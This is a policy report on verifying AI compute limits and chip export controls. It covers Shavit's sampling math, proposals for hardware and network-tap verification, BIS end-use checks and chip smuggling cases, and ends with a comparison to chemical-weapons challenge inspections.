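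Larger runs are easier to detect. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a fleet of one million H100s occupies almost 16,000 chips, or 1.6% of the fleet. About 150 samples a year give a 90% chance of detecting it.

| Run, spread over a year | Chips owned | Chips in the run | Samples a year for a 90% chance | Samples a year for a 4.2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 100,000 | 10 | 24,300 | 450 |
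| 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 | 314 | 771 | 15 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 15,855 | 152 | 3 |

The last column gives the number of samples that would deter the developer in the running example, which stands to gain $50 million and risks a $1.2 billion penalty. Sampling 15 of the 100,000 chips each year would deter the 10^25 run. If the gain were $1 billion, deterrence would require an 83% chance of detection, which takes about 600 samples. A government may also want a high detection rate for reasons other than deterrence. If it thinks the model itself is dangerous, it will want to find the run, because a fine does little to make up for missing it.

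If the rule forbids or regulates only runs above 10^25 FLOP, a snapshot from the first 10^25 operations does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the limit. To catch a run that ends at 10^25, inspectors would have to put half that figure into the formula, which doubles the sample to about 1,540. The formula also assumes that chips work at full speed, and slower chips would reduce the sample needed. At 40% of full speed, the run would need 785 chips, and about 310 samples would give a 90% chance of finding one.

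These numbers are small for an inspectorate. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year and estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10^25 FLOP across a world stock of 10 million chips. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

#### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the register lists every chip and that every chip's log works. If the developer runs its training on unregistered chips, the chance of catching it is zero, however many registered chips the inspectors sample.

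A developer might well profit from buying 314 chips without registering them. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, they would cost $9.4 million, much less than the $50 million gain. The 15,855 chips for the larger run would cost $476 million, so buying them would be worthwhile only for a much larger gain. The register therefore has to be most accurate for the runs that need the fewest chips.

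Shavit also accepts that some registered chips would have to be exempt from logging, because data-centre chips do other work, such as climate modelling, that nobody can reliably tell apart from training. Exempting just 1% of the 100,000 chips would leave 1,000 unlogged, more than three times as many as the smaller run needs. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already gone on sale by 2023, and many lack the security features the design relies on.

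Faulty logs could be just as serious a problem. If a developer finds a way to switch off logging without leaving traces, it can do this on every chip in the run, and inspectors could then sample all 314 chips and find no evidence of it.

### Is the declaration true, and is it complete?

Baker and colleagues distinguish two problems for inspectors. A developer may misdescribe the work it declares, for instance by understating the compute used in a run. It may also leave work out altogether, whether that work is done in a data centre that inspectors know about or in one that they don't. If inspectors catch 90% of false descriptions but only 3% of hidden data centres, the developer in the running example gains by building a hidden data centre, even if checks on declared runs improve.

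They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle address both problems.

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Early versions on sale, but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs research and new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors re-run samples of declared work | Needs research |
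| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already exists |

Several weak layers can deter together. If three independent layers each have a 2% chance of catching a violation, the overall chance of detection is 5.9%, which is above the 4.2% threshold. But this calculation requires the layers to be independent, and a developer that keeps a project to a small, loyal team weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

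Security features in the chips would give the most precise evidence, but they have a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke the security module in Intel processors with a laptop. Designers may not be able to repair such a flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The chip's buyer also has unlimited time to tamper with it in private. Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties, since engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to chips already in use.

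The verification layers that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, though only those who knew of a violation could report it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared so they can notice if it is wrong. They also warn that automation may reduce the number of people who work on a model, leaving fewer who could report a violation.

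### Taps, meters and prototypes

Later work has moved away from trusting the chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that cites work from 2026, starts with network taps on the cables into and out of a group of AI servers. The taps turn the traffic into hashes and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the developer keeps the traffic. The inspector can later pick hashes at random and require the developer to feed the matching data into sealed computers in the developer's data centre. Computers belonging to each side re-run the work and release a verdict only if they agree. If the developer changed the data in the meantime, it would no longer match the hash.

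Taps suit the everyday use of models better than their training. A few hundred chips can answer users' questions while exchanging very little data with the outside world, so a tap can keep up. In training, chips pass enormous amounts of data among themselves, so taps must either surround the whole cluster or sample some of its very fast internal links. Engineers are still finding out whether sampling those links is practical, so taps are unlikely to be an early way to check training compute.

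Two honest runs of the same program on different chips can give slightly different results, which makes it harder to check sampled work by re-running it. According to Cankaya, a system called Verde now produces identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of the calculations. This would let inspectors demand an exact match, which would make forgery harder.

Power meters offer a cruder check. Baker and colleagues would look for chips that draw more power than their declared work needs, or for declared work that takes suspiciously long. But the smaller run uses 314 chips, only 0.3% of its fleet, and the larger run uses 15,855, or 1.6% of its fleet. A check on total power with a 5% margin of error would miss both. Meters on individual chips could do better, but would require making and installing millions of them.

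Prototypes exist for some components. Cankaya reports that Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared types of network tap and run first experiments on "memory wipes". In a memory wipe, the inspector fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that has secretly kept a model in memory has no room for all the random data and cannot answer in time. Wiping the working memory of a group of servers should take tens of minutes, though wiping their disks would take hours. Cankaya is still asking other specialists to look for flaws in the plans for the complete system.

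In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a more ambitious device, a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip, reports on its work and could block work that breaks an agreed rule. To guard against sabotage at the factory, inspectors would take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, giving them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. For the 314 devices needed for the smaller run, the chance would be 27%, still high enough to deter the developer in the running example. For a single compromised device, the chance would be 0.1%, and Aarne and Petrie note that one might be enough to steal a model.

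#### Innocent mismatches

A mismatch between a hash and a record does not prove cheating. Cankaya gives the examples of a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory and checking software that misjudges an unusual case. The arrangement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every error as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let a cheat pass off a violation as a malfunction.

A larger sample also produces more false alarms. If 1% of honest chips produce a mismatch, 771 samples a year will lead to about eight false alarms, each of which needs an investigation. Fifteen samples a year will lead to about one every seven years. An inspectorate that only wants to deter might therefore do better with a small sample and a thorough inquiry into every mismatch. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on the steps of such an inquiry, which would require more disclosure at each step until they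 can tell an error from a deception.

### Finding hidden data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to locate AI chips and to confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run and that evaluators are testing the right model. It finds that most of these methods need years of research, but that inspectors with access could immediately start counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure that none leave.

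For undeclared data centres, they recommend tracking chips over searching for buildings. Only a few factories make the chips, whereas a data centre can be almost anywhere, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Tracking is harder for chips already in use and for exported chips that later go missing.

Whether a search for buildings could find a run depends on the run's size. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 15,855 of them need about 11 megawatts, before cooling. They would need a large electricity connection and give off heat that an infrared satellite might detect. The 314 chips fit in 40 servers, which could stand in a corner of any existing data centre.

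Baker and colleagues regard satellite images, public information and suppliers' records as useful supplements that a determined developer could evade, for example by building underground or underwater. But secret construction requires contractors, and each one adds to the risk that someone will reveal it.

### Honest disagreements about the figure

Even with a complete register and accurate logs, a developer and an inspector can reach different totals, because it is not obvious what counts as "training". In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The attempts use a lot of computing power, but the model's weights do not change during them.

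Suppose the provider in the earlier example really did train its 200-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens, using 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider then uses the model to generate 1 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and trains it on the best tenth. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. If only the training counts, the total is 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP and the model stays below the EU threshold. If the generation counts as well, the total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider has to notify the Commission. Inspecting chips cannot settle whether the generation counts, because the provider and the Commission agree about what the chips did.

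Synthetic data, which one model writes for training another, causes a similar problem. An older model with a trillion parameters uses 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP to write 2 trillion tokens. A rule could add this to the new model's total or leave it out. A developer that bought the text from another company might not know the figure.

Developers also build new models from old ones. Suppose that last year's model took 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and this year's update took 0.3 × 10^25. The developer could declare either 0.3 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^25, depending on whether the rule counts the compute used for last year's model. Shavit would require each run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce, so that nobody can pass off one long run as several short ones. That works if the developer has kept the records of the old run. If the developer started from a model that another company published, it may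 not be able to get those records.

Splitting a run across sites or companies can also make it harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart warn that separate groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. If four companies each do a quarter of a 5 × 10^26 run, each logs only 1.25 × 10^26. Shavit proposes sampling from all the owners' chips as if they were one fleet, but this takes many more samples for a run of a given size.

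Better methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models with those abilities. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year (an invented rate). A model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take an eighth of that in three years and fall below the threshold. If the government lowered the threshold to match, inspectors would need about 6,200 samples a year from the same 100,000 chips instead of 771. Baker and colleagues accept that this approach can't hold back a given ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap to develop.

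Cankaya doubts that compute totals are worth checking on their own, because they reveal little about what a model is for or how its developer uses it. He would rather collect evidence about each piece of work. But totals can still help inspectors decide which models to examine more closely. Regulators could avoid some disputes over definitions by asking for separate figures for initial training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any earlier model. Inspectors could then add up the figures under whatever definition applies, and a developer that read the definition differently would not appear to have lied.

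### Would ordinary logs be enough?

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for any of this technology. Under "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and job logs, question staff and examine the hardware, but not change anything. Companies already log their experiments and chip use, so giving inspectors access would be fairly simple. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and have AI agents search the rest. To find hidden projects, the two governments would compare chipmakers' sales records with declared compute and look at satellite images and electricity use.

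Scher and Thiergart partly agree, since they find that physical access can often replace missing technology. The commentary also responds well to the worry about trade secrets by noting that staff change jobs, companies get hacked and rivals learn much of what they want to know anyway. This argument is more persuasive for research ideas than for model weights, which a company can at least try to secure. Baker and colleagues point out that past arms-control agreements depended on keeping sensitive information safe during inspections, and a state that expects to lose its best models to inspectors may never sign.

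A more basic objection is that the company writes the logs. In the worst case that Cankaya considers, a government and all its companies work together to deceive the inspectors, and could give them false logs and staff trained to defend them. Logs are also useful only to someone who understands them, and OpenAI's staff took weeks to recognise the 2026 break-ins in theirs. Finally, inspectors inside a company cannot see a project located elsewhere. To detect one, they rely on the count of chips, which is also the weak point in Shavit's design.

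These objections are much weaker when a government inspects a company in its own country. Even a company that falsified its own logs could not alter the chipmaker's sales records or the power company's meter readings. With those records, the job logs and a spreadsheet, an inspector could probably expose a developer that had declared only half of its largest run. The same inspector would be very unlikely to find 314 chips in a fleet of 100,000, which is where random snapshots would add the most.

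## End-use checks on exported AI chips

The United States already has a right to inspect AI chips after they leave the country. Companies need a licence to send the most advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check that chips sold elsewhere are still where the buyer said they would be. Its officers look for the physical chips, so they don't need the logging hardware in Shavit's design. But they visit only a small share of the buyers they could.

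### How a check works

BIS calls these visits end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, an officer finds out whether a prospective buyer is genuine before anything ships. In a post-shipment verification, an officer looks for the goods at the buyer's premises. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. BIS analysts use shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports to pick out risky transactions, including shipments that needed no licence. BIS notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges the visit with the local US embassy's help. BIS then rates the check as favourable, unfavourable (there are signs that the buyer broke the rules) or unverified (the officer could not complete the check).

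An American officer cannot enter foreign premises without permission, so a buyer or its government can stop a check by refusing it. BIS is then supposed to put the buyer on an internal watch list, which leads to closer screening of later licence applications. It can also name the buyer on a public Unverified List, which makes exporting to the buyer harder. The most severe measure is the Entity List. A listed company's suppliers need a licence for everything covered by US export rules, and BIS normally refuses it. Export Compliance Daily reported 26 additions to that list for reasons that included evading end-use checks. Under a policy it announced in October 2022, BIS can add a company to the Unverified List if a government blocks a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List after another 60 days.

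BIS has often failed to act after an unverified check. The Office of Inspector General examined 94 such checks from 2022 and 2023, all on goods that might have reached Russia or Belarus. BIS never put 15 of the buyers on its watch list, and it added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. Only eight of the 94 checks led to a listing on the public Unverified List. In one case, a company ignored the request for a check and had no premises at its supposed address in Hong Kong. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. If BIS treats chip buyers the same way, refusing a check may have few consequences for a smuggler.

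### How likely is a check?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, which gives about six checks per 100 applications. The findings of a House bill, reproduced by Congress.wiki, list over 1,400 checks and over 45,000 applications for 2024, or about three per 100. Part of the rise in this ratio therefore comes from the fall in applications.

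Six per cent is only a rough guide to the inspection probability, q, because some checks concern goods that needed no licence, and one licence can cover several shipments. The Office of Inspector General compared checks with all items exported from the US and got less than 1%. BIS objected that this total includes farm produce and other goods that it has no reason to check or no authority over.

For AI chips, the number of officers in the right places matters more. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in early 2026, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. Officers abroad carry out 88% of the checks, so each averages about 147 a year, or three a week. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a single officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Smugglers send many of their chips through Southeast Asia.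 If that officer made 15 checks a year on AI chips and the region had 300 AI chip buyers (both invented numbers), each buyer would have a 5% chance of being checked that year.

BIS chooses which buyers to check, so suspicious ones are more likely to be checked. But its analysts searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and most of the analysts interviewed by auditors did not know about or use the bureau's targeting guidelines. Almost 20% of the Russia-related checks had an unfavourable or unverified result, which BIS cited as proof that the checks work. This shows that the analysts can find problems, but not how many they missed.

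The Office of Inspector General asked BIS to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying a fixed number would push officers to rush their visits. That worry is reasonable, but without a number BIS cannot commit to an inspection rate.

### Chips that got through

David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling." The scale is much less certain. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* gives an estimate of 140,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone, whereas RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that US officials put the total at only about 25,000 by July 2025. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* calculates that, at the higher figure, smuggled chips would provide about 10% of China's capacity for training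 AI models, and perhaps 40% on the highest estimates.

Court cases make the official estimate look low. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, those servers would contain about 50,000 chips, though some may have shipped after the officials made their estimate. The charges remain unproven. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

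Some of the best evidence came from outside the inspection system. In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters found a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips listed in the records of a Shanghai data-centre project. Shipping these chips to China has always required a licence. A Chinese company had offered the rack as collateral for a bank loan. The reporters entered its serial number in a public warranty database and traced the rack to a Taiwanese manufacturer, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A BIS officer would have needed the Chinese government's permission to see the rack.

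### Where the threat fails

Alice Huang used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. BIS did inspect Megaspeed. It opened an inquiry in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and visited the company with Singaporean officials in June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. BIS put the company on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, 17 months after the visit and amid a public scandal. Prosecutors have announced no charges. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and that Bloomberg found no evidence it diverted the Shanghai servers.

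The inspection took place, so a low q cannot explain the delay. Investigators sometimes hold back a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but those on this case had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings. The department and prosecutors have defended the investigation but have not explained why the listing took so long. Other buyers could have concluded that even a BIS visit need not lead to serious consequences.

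The penalty, L, is a bigger obstacle to deterring a typical smuggler. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald's description of the usual method, in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, sends them on to China and disappears. BIS can blacklist the shell company, but its owners can set up another. A fine also works only if whoever is fined has assets in a country that will help collect it.

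The maximum civil fine is too low even for a company that stays to pay it. The cap is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater. The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement* reports that Peters has said this is not enough to deter. Suppose a reseller's profit from diverting chips is 20% of their value (an invented figure). A fine of twice the value deters it only if the chance of getting caught is above 10%. Peters has suggested penalties that start at four times the value, which would lower that threshold to 5%. If 6% of buyers are checked and half the checks find the diversion, the chance is 3%, too low in either case. The threat of prison adds to L, but mainly for people whom American prosecutors can reach.

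Checks may also fail to detect diverted chips. In late 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to have Super Micro and Dell spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia. Smugglers told The Information, a technology news site, that they had got through Super Micro's inspections, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. An inspector who counts servers without confirming electronically which chips are inside can evidently miss a diversion. A visit also shows only where chips are on one day, so a buyer can pass a check and sell them the following week.

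#### Have companies changed their conduct?

BIS penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that too many businesses had seen export controls as a "cost of doing business" and that this had "changed dramatically", according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. He has an interest in saying so, and a few large cases account for much of the increase. A settlement with the software company Cadence made up $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025.

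Nvidia is the clearest example of a company that changed its behavior. It cut off Megaspeed within weeks of the government's request for its records. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress, it announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips must install its tracking software (The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026)). Nvidia depends on the US government's goodwill for future sales, so it has far more to lose than a shell company. But it was responding to an investigation and a political scandal, and there is little sign that the everyday risk of an end-use check had changed its behavior before.

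Smugglers seem less worried. Grunewald notes that some have described their work to American reporters. One of the Shanghai companies used Blackwell hardware to obtain a loan in late 2025, when BIS was already advertising its larger fines. Enforcement may still have an effect, but nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips from before and after the penalties rose. According to the Office of Inspector General, BIS has no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

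### Private export auditors

Grunewald, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes using private inspectors to raise q. Importers of AI chips would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor, which would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that did not carry it out. Accounting firms, product-testing companies and chip manufacturers could apply for accreditation.

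About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. That is 840 a year, nearly half the number BIS now does for all goods worldwide. Counting chips costs far less than examining a frontier model. Grunewald puts the cost of the chip inspections at $2.5 million a year, about $3,000 each and 0.005% of the value of the chips.

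The estimate depends on how concentrated the chips are. The figures here assume that sites are equal in size, auditors pick them at random, and a visit always reveals any diversion. With a million chips at about 140 sites of 7,000 each, 420 visits in six months give a 95% chance of detecting a diversion at any given site. If the same chips are spread over 1,400 sites, the chance falls to about 26%. Smugglers could therefore favour small buyers, which cost more per chip to audit.

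A private auditor can enter under its contract with the importer, which avoids much of the diplomacy that slows BIS down. But the importer chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Illinois. Manufacturers, which are supposed to check their customers, also have a conflict because they profit from every sale. If the charges against Super Micro's co-founder are true, an executive at one such company was helping to evade the controls. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself.

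Auditors would discover many diversions only after the shell company that imported the chips had gone. If importers had to pay a deposit before delivery and lost it if the chips disappeared, there would still be a penalty.

### Chips that report where they are

Location verification would check every chip remotely and leave inspectors to visit the suspicious ones. In the most common design, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a code that proves its identity. The round-trip time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A slow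 reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because network traffic can also delay replies from nearby chips. The method is also less useful for sites close to China's border.

Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers show BIS where their chips are and that they are genuine. It covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the Atlantic Council estimates were smuggled in 2024. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. It has not disclosed any penalty for customers that don't comply (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*) or said when the requirement takes effect (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026)).

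A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the tracking system, so BIS has to treat lost contact as a reason to inspect, even though ordinary faults will sometimes cause it. If 2,000 sites report and 1% of them lose contact each month because of such faults (both figures are invented), BIS would get 240 false alarms a year, equal to 13% of all its checks in 2025. To inspect that many, it would have to hire more officers or leave other goods unchecked.

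A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any hardware. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The limit is roughly the power of 760 H100s. To enforce this rule, inspectors will have to examine customer records and find out who owns the customers, which a shell company can conceal.

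#### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia objected to "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* makes the stronger objection that any tracking feature gives hackers something new to attack. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* would also have accepted regular on-site audits or, in some cases, a certificate from an American company that controls the chips. Allowing these alternatives answers much of the security objection, but an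 exporter could choose the method least likely to find a problem.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

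The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The maximum fine is twice the value of the shipment, so if BIS collected it on a $100 million shipment, the informant would receive $20 million to $60 million. An informant gets nothing if a shell company vanishes before it pays, so the reward gives employees of established companies the strongest reason to report violations.

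## Challenge inspections of chemical sites and special inspections of nuclear sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. If one of its 193 members suspects another of cheating, it can request a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory, declared or not, by inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Thakur and Haru (2006) record in the essay collection *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that some people in 1992 expected three or four requests a year. Bertha (2021) reports in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* that no member had made a request by the end of 2021, and no later request seems to have become public.

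### Routine visits and challenges

Members must declare their stockpiles, their weapons factories and any industrial plants that make certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors check these declarations on site. Greengarden, writing as a law student, reports in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections between April 1997 and October 2017, or about 320 a year. A member that misdescribes a declared plant therefore runs a real risk of a visit. But a member with a secret factory leaves it out of the declaration, and routine inspectors have no reason to go there. The drafters created the challenge inspection to cover this gap, which resembles the problem of hidden data centres.

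A member state requests a challenge inspection from the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. It has to explain what it suspects and why, but the convention sets no standard of evidence. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. That takes 31 votes, three-quarters of all council members, so a council member that abstains, stays away or cannot get instructions from its capital in time in effect supports the inspection. The accused state has no right to refuse. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada, in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's book, judges that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically.

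The OPCW cannot start a challenge inspection until one government accuses another and requests one, and it is difficult to get a government to do this. The European Commission, by contrast, can decide for itself to evaluate an AI model.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules give the accused state several days to prepare an undeclared site (reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

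| Latest time, counted from the team's arrival in the country | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The state learns which site the team wants to inspect |
| 12 hours after | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | The state accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 hours after | The team reaches the boundary |
| 108 hours after | The team gets access inside the requested boundary |

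The inspection itself may last 84 hours, counted continuously, unless the state agrees to more.

The accused state can thus have 120 hours' notice. Asada cites an arms-control expert's view that modern equipment could detect traces of a chemical agent in the vessel where it was made, even after extensive cleaning. Documents are easier to remove, because inspectors may search lorries leaving the site but not people or private cars. An AI developer with five days' notice would find it easier to hide evidence than a maker of nerve agent would, because deleted files may leave no trace unless an outsider already has a record of them.

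Inside the boundary, the two sides negotiate over each building under a procedure called managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit what inspectors can learn from chemical tests, or let them choose only a certain number of rooms to enter. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation.

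### What governments learned from trial inspections

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries. It says that Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had all held trial challenge inspections by 2002. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop that in Britain's trials at its own government sites, no building had proved too sensitive for some form of access, provided that the staff prepared it carefully. He also said that hosts earned trust by being open wherever they had nothing secret to protect, but that when a host seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected it was steering them.

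The convention allows the accusing state to send an observer. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect, so the hosts confined him to a small room. In response, he called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information.

Other trials exposed practical problems. At one chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the inspectors could not search them all. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75% of what they heard. The OPCW's staff estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site.

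The workshop also discussed a fictional inspection in which the host let the team choose five of a laboratory's 15 rooms at random. If the evidence is in one room, the team has a one-in-three chance of choosing it. If it is spread over three rooms, the chance of choosing at least one of them is 74%. Several participants would have wanted the team to walk past all 15 open doors before choosing.

The British trials concentrated on how to protect secrets. They are good evidence that an honest state can admit inspectors without revealing much secret information, but weaker evidence of how often inspectors would catch a dishonest state. The first finding should interest AI developers worried about protecting their model weights.

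### Iran and the cost of asking

In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent in violation of the convention. Iran denied it. The United States repeated its accusation but did not request a challenge inspection, so inspectors never tested the claim.

Tucker suggests that Washington may have been reluctant to reveal its intelligence. A request can be vague, but inspectors need precise details to know where to look, and whatever an accuser tells the Executive Council is likely to leak. An accuser also has to consider that the other side can demand an inspection in return. Cuba, for example, had accused the United States of violating the convention at its Guantánamo Bay naval base. In 2002 the OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections, so each one would have taken money from routine visits.

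A government can also raise its suspicions privately, as the United States did with several members. This costs less and causes less offence, but it warns a member that is cheating, which can then start removing evidence. Russia, China and Iran have argued that a member must exhaust such consultations before it can request an inspection. The European Union disagrees, pointing out that negotiators changed "shall" to "should, whenever possible" in the passage on consultations.

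An inspection that finds nothing can also hurt the accuser. Suppose the accuser is 90% sure that a stockpile exists, but inspectors have only a 10% chance of finding it if it does, perhaps because they may go to the wrong site (both figures are invented). The inspection then has a 91% chance of finding nothing. That result should lower the probability of a stockpile only from 90% to 89%, but the accused state could present it as an acquittal, making it harder for the accuser to win support for sanctions.

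A government that makes accusations without requesting an inspection also avoids the risk of being embarrassed when inspectors find nothing. The United States and Britain justified their 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by its supposed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By that October, American search teams had found no chemical or biological weapons there, according to *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders, Hart and colleagues, 2003).

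Greengarden suggests remedies for some of these problems. Several states could request an inspection together, so that no single state becomes the target of retaliation. They could cite any available videos and other public evidence instead of revealing secret sources. If the inspectors found nothing, the accusers could request another inspection, because the convention sets no limit on requests.

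### Syria and the alternatives to a challenge

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a large sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, led the United States to threaten military action. It declared a stockpile, which an international operation then destroyed. But reports of chlorine attacks followed in 2014, and in April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

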